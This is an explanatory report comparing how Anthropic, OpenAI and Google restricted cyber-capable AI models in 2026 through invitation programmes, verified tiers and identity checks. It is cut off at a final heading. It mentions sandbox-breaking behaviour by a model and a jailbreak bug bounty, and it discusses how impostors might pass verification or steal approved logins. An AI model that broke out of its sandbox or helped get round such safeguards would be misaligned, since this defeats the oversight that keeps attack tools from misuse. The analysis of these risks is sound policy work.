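# Who may use restricted dual-use AI: verified tiers and invited partners

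## Dual-use models and two ways of choosing their users

A dual-use capability can serve both protection and attack. Examples in AI include help with advanced biology and, most prominently, skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In 2026, two American companies, Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of the GPT models), decided that some of their models had too much of this skill for unrestricted release. Each now offers general versions with safeguards (trained refusals and automatic filters that block or reroute risky requests) and keeps more permissive versions for users it has approved. At first, the companies chose those users in different ways.

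Much of the evidence that AI models can find and exploit software flaws comes from their developers. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites similar evidence from a software maker. Mozilla counted 271 bugs that Mythos had identified for version 150 of its Firefox browser, 180 of them high-severity.

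### One request, two possible senders

A proof of concept is a small program that demonstrates a flaw by exploiting it. Defenders routinely ask for them, because a security team with a long list of suspected flaws has to decide which to fix first and persuade engineers to fix them. Pesoli and colleagues argue that defenders use proofs of concept mainly to show impact, set priorities and justify repairs. In their cost model, the cost of one finding with proven impact is the total cost of generating reports, validating them and testing their impact, divided by the number of reports that are both genuine and exploitable. Suppose a scan yields 1,000 reports, of which 200 are genuine and 50 are both genuine and exploitable. The team identifies those 50 by trying to exploit the 200. If its model refuses to try, the team must do the work by hand or go without proof of impact.

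An attacker can start from the same proof-of-concept program. Buyers on the offensive side who pay high prices expect more than that, namely a reliable, stealthy chain of exploits. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that in 2024 offered $5–7 million for ways into an iPhone that Apple did not know about. But a proof of concept is a step towards such a chain, and there is no obvious point at which further work stops being useful to defenders.

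Much simpler requests are ambiguous too. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone about to patch the code or someone about to break into a system that runs it.

Bayes' rule shows why a better filter does not solve this. The odds that a sender is an attacker, given the request, equal the prior odds multiplied by a ratio, which is the probability that an attacker would send that request divided by the probability that a defender would. When both are equally likely to send the same words, the ratio is one and the request does not change the odds, so the operator can only block everyone who sends it or no one. Filters can catch requests that contain clues, such as a stated wish to do harm, but a careful attacker leaves those out.

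Evidence from outside the conversation can help distinguish defenders from criminals. A passport, a business registration or a public record of reporting flaws responsibly is easier for a real defender to produce than for a criminal. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) bases its case on this, arguing that risk depends on the user and the signals of trust around that user as well as on the model. The evidence is more useful the harder it is to fake, and it loses most of its value if an attacker can take over an approved person's account.

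### One model with two sets of safeguards

A developer that has decided whom to trust needs a technical way to treat those users differently. Anthropic uses a single underlying model and changes what surrounds it. On 9 June 2026 it launched that model as Claude Fable 5 for the general public and as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Both belong to what the company calls the Mythos class, models with at least the cyber capability of Mythos Preview.

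In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers check for risky requests. When a classifier detects one about cybersecurity, or about biology and chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. The same happens with attempts at distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch. Mythos 5 ran without the cyber classifiers. Anthropic could also lift only some safeguards, and it planned to remove the biology safeguards for biologists while keeping the cyber ones.

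Anthropic admitted that it had tuned Fable's classifiers to be stricter than ideal, and it has since loosened them. In early testing of Fable 5.2, released in November, the company recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with the previous version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The classifiers still block penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points) and exploit writing. The safeguards may have little effect on performance in other subjects. On one test of scientific research tasks listed in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and the company attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards were triggered.

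The method's weakness is that the public version contains everything the restricted version does, so anyone who defeats the classifiers has access to Mythos. Anthropic reported that outside testers found no universal jailbreak, a general technique for getting round the safeguards, in more than 1,000 hours of a bug bounty. It also reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic conceded that preventing such techniques completely is probably impossible. It says it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

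### A separately trained permissive variant

OpenAI took a different approach at the top of its range, introducing GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April 2026. OpenAI built it by fine-tuning GPT-5.4, its general model, which means training the finished model further for a particular use. OpenAI described the new version as "cyber-permissive". It refuses legitimate security work less often than GPT-5.4 and can analyse compiled software for flaws or malicious code without the source code.

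For most approved users, though, OpenAI also loosens the filters around an ordinary model. This setting, called reduced refusals, blocks less security work but keeps some prohibitions. So by May there were three levels of access, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how they differ by comparing responses to the same requests at neighbouring levels.

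The first request was for a working exploit, with documentation, of a published flaw in React Server Components, a common web technology. The standard GPT-5.5 either flagged the conversation or declined, and offered safer help such as a tool to check which software versions were vulnerable. The same model with trusted access wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. The next request was to run that exploit against a live internet address. The model with trusted access gave only advice on checking systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the specialised variant, built the attack, broke into a test service and returned details of the machine.

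The vendor picked these examples, so they are weak evidence of how consistently the levels hold, but they do illustrate the logic. The user's permission to attack that address came with the account, not from anything in the wording of the second request. If OpenAI has approved the wrong person, or the right person strays outside the agreed targets, the wording will not reveal it.

GPT-5.5-Cyber was hardly better at hacking than GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had trained the variant mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to win on every cyber test. People without approval therefore faced more refusals, but their model was about as capable. That has changed with the latest successor, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced it on 5 November as a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while keeping within the scope its users set. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens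 GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays the company's claim that it beats GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general flagship, on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. If the claim holds up outside OpenAI's own benchmarks, a person who gets around Astra's refusals still has the weaker tool, and so does an honest defender whom OpenAI has turned down.

### Structured access

Either form of restriction works only while the model stays on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, called this arrangement "structured access" in a 2022 paper. People use the model through a controlled service, and the developer withholds the weights, the numerical parameters that would let anyone run and modify the model themselves. OpenAI offered GPT-3 in roughly this way in 2020.

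The 2026 schemes build on that idea by sorting users more finely, and Anthropic has also tried sorting by the kind of output users receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a finished product such as a suggested patch. Since August, the company has therefore let business customers without direct access to Mythos use it through Anthropic's code-scanning tool.

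These access restrictions don't work for open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and the developer cannot control who runs them. OpenAI wrote in February that it expected many cyber-capable models soon, including open-weight ones. If that is right, restricting one company's model gives defenders some time, and it matters a good deal who gets access during that time.

### Invitation and application

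In an invitation programme, the developer picks the organisations that receive a restricted model. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive use of the Mythos models, began as one. Under identity-tiered access, anyone eligible may apply and be verified, and their level of access depends on the evidence they supply. OpenAI's programme, first called Trusted Access for Cyber and now Daybreak Trusted Access, works this way. Its two tiers are Blue, the usual starting point for security teams, and Red, for more advanced work.

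| | Invitation (Project Glasswing at its launch) | Identity-tiered access (Daybreak Trusted Access) |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | Anthropic, by selecting an organisation | The person or organisation that applies |
| What the user must prove | A role in building or maintaining critical software | Identity, a legitimate defensive purpose and, for higher access, more evidence of both |
| What the user receives | Claude Mythos Preview and credits to pay for its use | Reduced refusals on general models; at the upper tier, specialised cyber models as well |
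| Whom the company can refuse | Anyone, simply by not inviting them | Any applicant, after a review |

The last row matters most to organisations without access. An organisation that is never invited has no decision to contest and isn't told what evidence is missing. It can lobby, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. An applicant, by contrast, gets an answer and may be able to reapply. Under Anthropic's later application scheme, the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), a rejected applicant can try again after seven days with better evidence, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

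OpenAI has made this a matter of principle. In April it wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it would rely on objective criteria such as know-your-customer checks, which banks use to verify their clients' identity and legitimacy. Coming a week after Glasswing's launch, the statement reads like a reply to Anthropic.

OpenAI applies this principle less strictly in practice. From its first day, its programme had an invite-only route to more permissive models, and GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to a limited group of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI says it now also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. An identity document cannot establish this, so someone at the company has to judge it, much as someone at Anthropic had to judge which software was critical.

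Anthropic later explained that inviting a few organisations with critical software to join Glasswing gave them time to find and fix flaws before comparable models became generally available or reached malicious actors. A company that wants to begin at once with the software most people depend on can list partners to invite faster than it can build a fair system for admitting strangers, but it will miss good defenders it has never heard of. Even at launch, maintainers of open-source software could apply for access through a separate Anthropic programme.

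### From February to November 2026

The main steps came in this order:

- **5 February.** OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.
- **7 April.** Anthropic announces Project Glasswing with eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 further organisations.
- **14 April.** OpenAI adds tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, and says it is expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.
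- **9 June.** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to existing Mythos users. Only days later, as Quartz (2026) reported, a US export-control directive led to a shutdown of both.
- **6 October.** Anthropic relaunches the CVP with three tiers (Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access) and extends it to Mythos models.
- **9 November.** Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2 together with Fable 5.2. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) the company points organisations that want Mythos to its application programmes.

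Over these nine months the two schemes became more alike. In June, when Anthropic's broader programme was still only a plan, Axios already described the two companies as converging on selective access. Anthropic has changed its scheme more since then. It had promised a Cyber Verification Program in a footnote to the Glasswing announcement, but for months that programme covered only its less restricted Opus and Sonnet models, at a single level. Since October, independent researchers have been able to apply to use a Mythos model, though only at the lowest tier. The invited members of Glasswing are moving into the highest tier, which others can now try to reach.

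OpenAI has meanwhile become more selective in its upper tiers. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, and even organisations that already hold Red need further approval from OpenAI to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI warns that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access.

The programmes still differ in two ways. The US government takes part in reviewing applications for Anthropic's highest tier, as Anthropic openly states, whereas OpenAI describes the review of Daybreak applications as its own. Anthropic also includes Mythos in every CVP tier and varies the safeguards by tier, while OpenAI reserves its specialised cyber models for Red and gives Blue users its general ones. The newest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, works the same for Blue users as for any other customer.

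## Choosing partners by invitation

Anthropic picked the first members of Project Glasswing before it announced the programme on 7 April 2026, and many had already used Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks by then. The eleven launch partners from outside the company included two security vendors, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and one bank, JPMorganChase. The other eight make or support software or hardware that many organisations build on: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the Linux Foundation, Cisco, NVIDIA and Broadcom.

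The announcement did not name the 40-plus organisations that joined alongside them. It described these organisations as ones that build or maintain critical software infrastructure and would scan both their own systems and open-source code. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the membership at around 50 companies in technology and finance as well as the Pentagon. Outsiders therefore knew the general type of organisation for most members but could not check how well any of them fitted it.

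### The June expansion

On 2 June Anthropic announced roughly 150 more organisations, bringing the total to about 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new group covers industries that had few members in the first, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Its members are based in more than 15 countries. Many are vendors, meaning companies or non-profits whose code a lot of other organisations rely on.

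The same announcement contains the closest thing Glasswing has to a published criterion. Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The figure describes the chosen partners but doesn't work as a threshold, because Anthropic claims it only for most of them. The company also didn't explain how it made the estimates or what counts as being affected, which could range from losing card payments for an afternoon to having medical records exposed. An organisation outside the programme therefore can't tell whether it would qualify.

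The criterion depends more on a company's reach than on its size. A company with 30 employees could meet it if enough products contain its software, while a large employer that buys all its software from others might not.

Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. The announcement doesn't list them.

### Credits and donations

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the launch partners and other participants, to last through the research preview. After that, the price would be $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of one.) At those prices, the full $100 million would pay for 4 trillion tokens of reading or 800 billion of writing. Split equally among the first 50 or so members, it would be about $2 million each. Anthropic didn't say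 how it would divide the money, and its June announcement mentions no further credits for the newcomers.

The credits matter because Mythos Preview is expensive. Pesoli and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model at the time, at $5 and $25, a fifth of Mythos Preview's prices. Apple can afford the difference, but a non-profit invited without credits might have had to leave the model mostly unused.

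Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations to help maintainers respond to the new situation. Of this, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security projects, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. The pledge of credits is 25 times as large, which looks lopsided given that by June Anthropic was saying the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. Many partners do use the model to write patches, so some of the credits pay for repair. But somebody still has to review each patch before it goes out, and credits can't pay for that work.

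### Ranking defenders by criticality and maturity

The idea of choosing defenders by their importance is older than Glasswing. A 2025 framework set out how an AI developer might do it under the name "differential access", which means shaping who can use a model with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers.

The framework has three approaches, and the choice among them depends mainly on how capable the model is. With a lower-risk model, a developer promotes access by opening it to everyone or even paying important defenders to adopt it. With a riskier model, the developer manages access by vetting users and giving some more access than others. The third approach, deny by default, admits only a select few defenders and is for models that would give a poorly resourced hacker the abilities of a state. The framework uses capability as a stand-in for risk, on a scale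 borrowed from the UK AI Security Institute that runs from 0 (no cybersecurity skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model's rating is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another counts as a 5.

The developer then ranks defenders on two measures. Criticality is how much the digital world or essential services depend on the organisation. Maturity combines how well the organisation protects itself with how readily it could use an AI system. The maker of a major operating system scores high on both, which makes it a "keystone defender". A power or water company may be critical but short of specialists. An independent security researcher is usually mature but less critical, because an attack on the researcher would harm few people. The researcher's work in finding flaws may still protect many.

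Keystone defenders and the critical organisations with low maturity come first in the framework's order of priority, and researchers come after them. All are supposed to meet a baseline that includes moderate security, no history of malicious behaviour, no major regulatory violations and some means of monitoring how staff use the model. A set of sample tiers shows how a developer might turn the ranking into levels of access:

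| Tier | Who | Why | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keystone defenders, such as makers of operating systems, security vendors and software suppliers | They can use new tools well and guard them, and an attack on them would harm many others | Almost anything, including fully automated operations that are clearly malicious in form |
| 2 | Smaller infrastructure-security vendors, start-ups, security researchers | They have less capacity, are harder to vet in large numbers, and matter less to others if attacked | Write proof-of-concept exploits, but not plan a detailed attack on a named target |
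| 3 | Everyone else | No reason given | Use the model with its safeguards on |

Glasswing's launch list closely matches the first tier. Apart from government agencies, the framework profiles six keystone defenders: Apple, Microsoft, Linux, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and Cisco. All six were launch partners in 2026, with Linux represented by the Linux Foundation. One of the framework's example schemes also resembles Glasswing. In that scheme, a developer brings together a small, trusted group of keystone defenders to reduce software flaws and try out new tools quickly.

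This overlap is weak evidence that Anthropic's choice was not arbitrary. Other people applying similar criteria had arrived at the same names, but anyone asked to list important technology companies would probably start with those six.

The two measures conflict further down the list. Keystone defenders have strong commercial reasons to adopt AI anyway, while critical organisations with few specialists need extra help. Tight restrictions can leave water utilities, schools and healthcare facilities further behind. Anthropic's June expansion into power, water and healthcare moved towards this group, but its security requirements will tend to exclude the group's weakest organisations. Inviting their suppliers partly solves the problem, because a water utility that could never keep Mythos secure can still install fixes from a vendor that can.

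Another scheme in the framework avoids the conflict by giving users no access to the model. A government or other trusted operator would use it to attack organisations' systems on request, then hand over the findings. The organisation would get a realistic test without having to secure anything, although the operator could run only as many tests as its staff could handle.

### The case for a short list

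The best argument for invitation concerns the work that follows the discovery of a flaw. Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost of checking by multiplying the number of reports by the hours each one takes and the hourly wage. They calculate the cost of triage and review in the same way, but count only genuine reports. In the earlier example, a scan produces 1,000 reports, of which 200 are genuine flaws. If each report takes two hours to check and each genuine flaw takes ten hours to review and fix, someone has to supply 4,000 hours of work, half for checking and half for review and repair.

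A software maker that scans its own code pays for the hours of work, knows the code, and can send the fix to every user. If outsiders run the scan, much of the work falls to a maker that never asked for it, which in open source may mean a few volunteers. Pesoli and colleagues expect this to affect open-source projects most, because models can produce reports faster than people can review them. This is a good reason to give a flaw-finding model first to those who can repair the flaws.

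The repairs then also help people outside Glasswing. A patch to the Linux kernel protects servers at organisations that would fail any security check Anthropic might set. Choosing partners by criticality can therefore benefit those left out, provided they install their updates. It does not help with software they wrote themselves or systems they set up badly, because vendors don't ship patches for those.

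A short list is also easier to guard. Restricting a model makes every approved user a target, because stealing a login may be easier than defeating the safeguards. Fifty organisations with professional security teams give an intruder fewer openings than thousands of accounts would. Some risk remains, and there was unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April, the month it launched.

Finally, invitation is meant to provide time before equivalent capabilities spread. Anthropic at first expected that to happen within 6 to 18 months, according to the Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the Changing Institutional Economics of Bugs* (2026). By June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and thought those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse.

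However, if an attacker steals or builds a comparable model during the restricted period, everyone off the list has to face it with older tools. The 2025 framework calls this danger "offensive overhang", and it grows as the restriction gets stricter.

Anthropic's own releases also shortened the lead for members who joined late. On 2 June the company wrote that it lacked the robust safeguards needed to release Mythos-level capabilities generally, and that it knew of no other developer that had them. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public. The 150 newcomers could still gain something the public lacked, but from then on their advantage depended on Fable's safeguards continuing to work.

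### A private company as gatekeeper

Glasswing let one company, Anthropic, decide whose code would be checked first, and therefore whose customers would be safer first. Scorah and Petras (2026) object in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* that Anthropic turned to a handpicked group, and argue that workers and watchdogs need to be involved too.

More seats could change the result, as the 100-million figure shows. Counting the people affected favours software with a worldwide market. The health records system of a country with five million people falls far short of the figure, even if an attack on it would be a national disaster. A public body might decide that worldwide reach should still take priority, but it would normally have to explain that choice to somebody, which Anthropic did not have to do.

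Anthropic has conceded part of this. At the launch it said that no single organisation could solve these problems, and suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be ideal for hosting such work in the medium term. Before the June expansion it spent several weeks working with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. The government later took part in reviewing top-tier applications, which brings in a public authority, though one that answers to a single country.

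Setting up an independent body to choose partners would have used up some of the time the programme was meant to gain. That was a reasonable justification for Anthropic choosing them itself in April, but it weakens the longer the company continues to do so.

Outsiders also have trouble checking what the programme achieves. Anyone can test a claim about a public model by running it, but nobody outside Glasswing could run Mythos Preview, and a confidentiality policy bound the members. Anthropic has taken some steps to address this. For many flaws that were still unpatched in April, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a text that change if any character in the text changes. Once Anthropic releases the details of a flaw, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had that text in April. It also promised a public report within 90 days. Tech Brew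 reports that Anthropic later changed its confidentiality policy to let partners share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public.

These measures help outsiders confirm that particular flaws were real, but they don't show how many attempts each discovery took, how many false reports came with it, or whether a cheaper model would have found the same flaw. A company deciding whether to pay for a similar scan needs to know all of that. Pesoli and colleagues conclude more broadly that defenders can't safely depend on a handful of providers for access and auditability, so they want open-weight models among the options.

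### Familiar names and rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are launch partners, and their cloud services also sell access to Mythos Preview. This overlap makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether Anthropic chose a company for its importance or because they already did business together. It doesn't prove favouritism, since all three would belong on any list of critical software makers.

Important projects with no sales department are more telling cases. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool included in a vast range of devices and programs. According to *Project Glasswing and cybersecurity*, a commentary by the security firm Liverton Security, he was not part of Glasswing and said the initial group left out many projects that the internet depends on. The firm adds that Anthropic did not respond publicly.

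Anthropic has responded to the general complaint, though not to Stenberg himself. Open-source maintainers already had their own application route, and in June the company said it would give priority in further expansion to maintainers of critical open-source software, along with more infrastructure providers and safety testers. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing's 200 or so members are at most about a thousandth of that. Anthropic could hardly pick the rest one by one, and it said in the same announcement that it intended to scale up the Cyber Verification Program.

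Being left out hurts a company most when a competitor has access. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) reports that shares in seven security companies fell by between 5% and 11% after Fortune revealed in March that Mythos existed. Two of the seven, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were among the launch partners in April. The other five (Zscaler, SentinelOne, Okta, Netskope and Tenable) were not, although any of them may have been among the unnamed 40. A security vendor with the model can, before its rivals can, strengthen its products and learn what attacks by such a model look like.

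In *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the 'AI Avengers'*, published by ProMarket, Madhavi Singh warns that the exclusive consortium could break antitrust law and calls for regulatory oversight to keep it from becoming a front for a cartel. Its members include direct competitors, and they share sensitive information with one another. However, information about software flaws is very different from information about prices, and the looser confidentiality policy makes it harder to say that members keep what they learn to themselves. The model itself, which provides the commercial advantage, remained exclusive. Neither of Anthropic's two Glasswing announcements discusses competition between its partners and the firms left out.

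### Google's restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google, a Glasswing partner that also competes with Anthropic, announced its own restricted programme, the Fairwind Program, on 2 September with more than 650 partners (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*), over three times as many as Glasswing had after its expansion. Fairwind partners started with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a smaller model for security work. On 30 September Google introduced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, which only Fairwind members could use outside the company (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). Their version had its cyber guardrails removed. Diario TI's *Google reserva el primer acceso a Gemini 4 Argon* adds that only some Fairwind partners received it.

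Google has published more of a selection rule than Anthropic did. Flynn names three groups that come first:

- governments and national cyber authorities
- operators of critical infrastructure in healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance
- core technology platforms whose fixes reach millions of users downstream

Here too, partners are chosen by criticality, for much the same reason. Flynn describes an "adaptation window" in which trusted defenders can harden their systems before attackers exploit the new capabilities.

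Organisations apply for Fairwind, however, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* directs them to their Google Cloud account team. Google then checks their security history and ethical record. *Fairwind Program* also includes the kind of security terms that Anthropic's June announcement leaves out. Members must use phishing-resistant logins, restrict the cyber model to their own security teams and track which employees use it. They may not share or resell access.

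Argon's first release therefore combined the two methods. An organisation could ask to join Fairwind, but Google then chose which members got the stronger model, and the three priority groups are too broad to explain that choice. The application route also favours existing customers, because an applicant must already have a Google Cloud account team to contact.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers on 13 October, thirteen days after the first, restricted release. Glasswing's original partners had nine weeks between the programme's launch and the release of Fable 5. An organisation can scan a lot of code in thirteen days, but many would struggle to write, test and distribute the fixes in that time. The members' main advantage may be access to the version without cyber guardrails, if Google continues to withhold it from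 the public.

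## Checking who an applicant is

A developer that accepts applications from strangers has to find out who they are. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's April expansion as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets them. Anthropic now takes applications too, so it also has to establish who its applicants are.

Both companies use Persona Identities, an identity-verification firm, to check documents. Passing Persona's check doesn't guarantee access, because each company then decides whether the applicant is eligible.

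### An individual applicant

An independent researcher who looks for software flaws in her spare time may keep running into refusals. To apply to OpenAI, she needs a paid plan and a hardware security key on her account before she can start the identity check. She must also be at least 18 and in a region where Daybreak is available.

The check includes a government identity document, know-your-customer checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The applicant may also have to take a selfie. Under OpenAI's general rules, set out in *API Organization Verification*, each person can verify only one account or organisation, and further attempts may lead to a block.

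An applicant to Anthropic's programme can be on any paid plan. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, she must have a physical identity document with her, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and a phone with a camera in case Persona, the verification provider, asks for a live selfie. Software compares her face with the photo on the document and tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, which Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* calls liveness detection. She then describes her security work and accepts the programme's terms.

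It's less clear whether an individual applicant needs a record of reporting flaws. When Anthropic relaunched the programme in October, Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* both described eligible researchers as people with such a record. Anthropic's current instructions for Defense Access, the only tier open to individuals, don't list proof of one among the things to prepare. A newcomer can therefore apply, although reviewers may still look for a record.

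### An organisation

A company applies to OpenAI through an intake form, which an administrator of its account must approve and submit. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the next steps. Persona emails the contact named on the form and asks for a "Know Your Business" check, the company equivalent of a know-your-customer check. OpenAI then checks the company's eligibility and suitability itself, and tells the company whether it qualifies for Blue, Red or both. Governments apply through a separate form.

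For business verification in general, OpenAI asks for the company's legal name exactly as it appears in official records, its address and, in some cases, a tax or registration number. It may check these against official registers, screen the company for risk, and ask the person applying to show that they have authority to act for the company.

The form is also a contract. In a Telugu version of OpenAI's form, which has its legal terms in English, the applicant company guarantees that its answers are true and agrees to report any important change. A false answer is a serious breach of the agreement. If somebody misuses the company's access and a third party claims damages, the company must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual cap on its liability. Governments that cannot legally accept this term are exempt. These terms give an established company good reason to answer carefully, but they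 would do little to deter a shell company with no assets.

Anthropic similarly has an owner or administrator submit one application for the whole organisation, from an account on the organisation's email domain if it has one. That person supplies the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, and completes the identity check personally. The application must explain what the security team does and how it will use Claude.

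The organisation must also state that it has the required security controls in place. Defense Access requires only basic login protections, while Red Team Access adds several more controls, including background checks. Anthropic doesn't let applicants edit or withdraw an application after submitting it, and approval doesn't carry over to an organisation's other accounts, so a company that applies from the wrong account has to start again.

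### What the evidence proves

The documents have to answer four separate questions, and the companies can check some answers much better than others.

| Question | What a company can check | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Is the applicant a real person? | Physical identity document and a selfie that matches it | That the person isn't applying on behalf of someone else |
| Does the person belong to the organisation? | Email address on its domain, or papers showing authority to act for it | At OpenAI, the signatory's statement that they may sign |
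| Does the organisation do security work? | Accreditation, certificates, public credit for finding flaws | Its description of its work and plans |
| Has the owner of a system authorised a particular test? | Reports or contracts from earlier jobs | That every later test will have permission too |

A registration number is weak evidence that someone belongs to a company. In the United Kingdom, for example, anyone can look up a company's name, address and number for free, so an impostor can copy all three. An email address on the company's domain is better evidence, because an impostor would need access to its mail system. Being an administrator of an AI account adds little evidence by itself, because whoever opened the account may have made up the organisation's name.

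Didit's *Business Verification for AI API Access* argues that proving a person is real doesn't show that the company is real or who runs it. Didit sells identity checks, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It also points out that in February 2026 Anthropic promised stronger verification for educational and start-up accounts after attempts to copy its models. Programmes for these users often have generous terms and easy entry, which makes them attractive to someone applying under false pretences.

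Authorisation is the hardest thing to verify in advance, because most of the tests haven't been planned when the organisation applies. Neither company asks applicants to supply the system owner's permission for each future test. OpenAI forbids unauthorised testing by contract, while Anthropic asks some applicants to confirm that they get permission for every test.

### Evidence for Red Team Access

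Anthropic asks for the most detailed evidence from organisations that want to do red teaming, which means playing the attacker to find weaknesses. Several of the accepted forms of evidence refer to CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws.

| Applicant | What Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of a security programme; the team's name, leader and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; one proof of the team's skill |
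| Testing firm | One of these in the firm's own name: a listing as an organisation that assigns CVE numbers, full membership of FIRST (an association of incident-response teams), a recent CVE credit, or a testing accreditation such as CREST, CHECK or FedRAMP 3PAO |
| Government red team | The team's name, leader and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; one proof of the team's skill |

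A company can prove that it has a security programme by sending the cybersecurity section of its latest annual report, a current certificate under the ISO/IEC 27001 security standard, or a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor examines how its controls worked over a period. A paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months also counts. Operators of critical infrastructure can instead cite a security obligation in their sector, but they must also show that they are listed in the sector's registry.

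In-house and government teams can prove their skill with professional certifications in offensive security, public research or conference talks, or an internal test report with the sensitive parts removed.

The requirements for testing firms are shorter, though a firm with none of the listed credentials must supply more documents. A recent CVE credit may be the easiest credential for an impostor to obtain, because a front company could earn one by finding and reporting a single genuine flaw. This would take some skill, however, and Anthropic warns that the right evidence doesn't guarantee approval.

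A testing firm also needs a separate approval before it uses Claude for clients, because a tier covers only the firm's internal work. For a service run by the firm's own staff, Anthropic asks how the service works, who operates the model, what customers receive and which company officer signs off. It doesn't list the clients' written permission as something to prepare, even though testing firms mainly attack systems that belong to others.

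Anthropic comes closest to checking authorisation in Specialized Access, its highest tier. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test systems such as power grids or interbank networks, and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. They show this authorisation for a type of system rather than for each test. Help Net Security reports that existing Glasswing members need no new approval for the models they already use, so they skip this step.

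OpenAI tells applicants much less about what evidence it will accept. It says it may ask about an organisation's cybersecurity capabilities, the work it wants to do and "verification or trust information", but it doesn't say which certificates or memberships count. Honest applicants can prepare more easily with a published list, but impostors can also use it to learn what to collect. Anthropic reduces that risk by preferring sources its reviewers can check independently, such as public registries. It says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

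### Decision times

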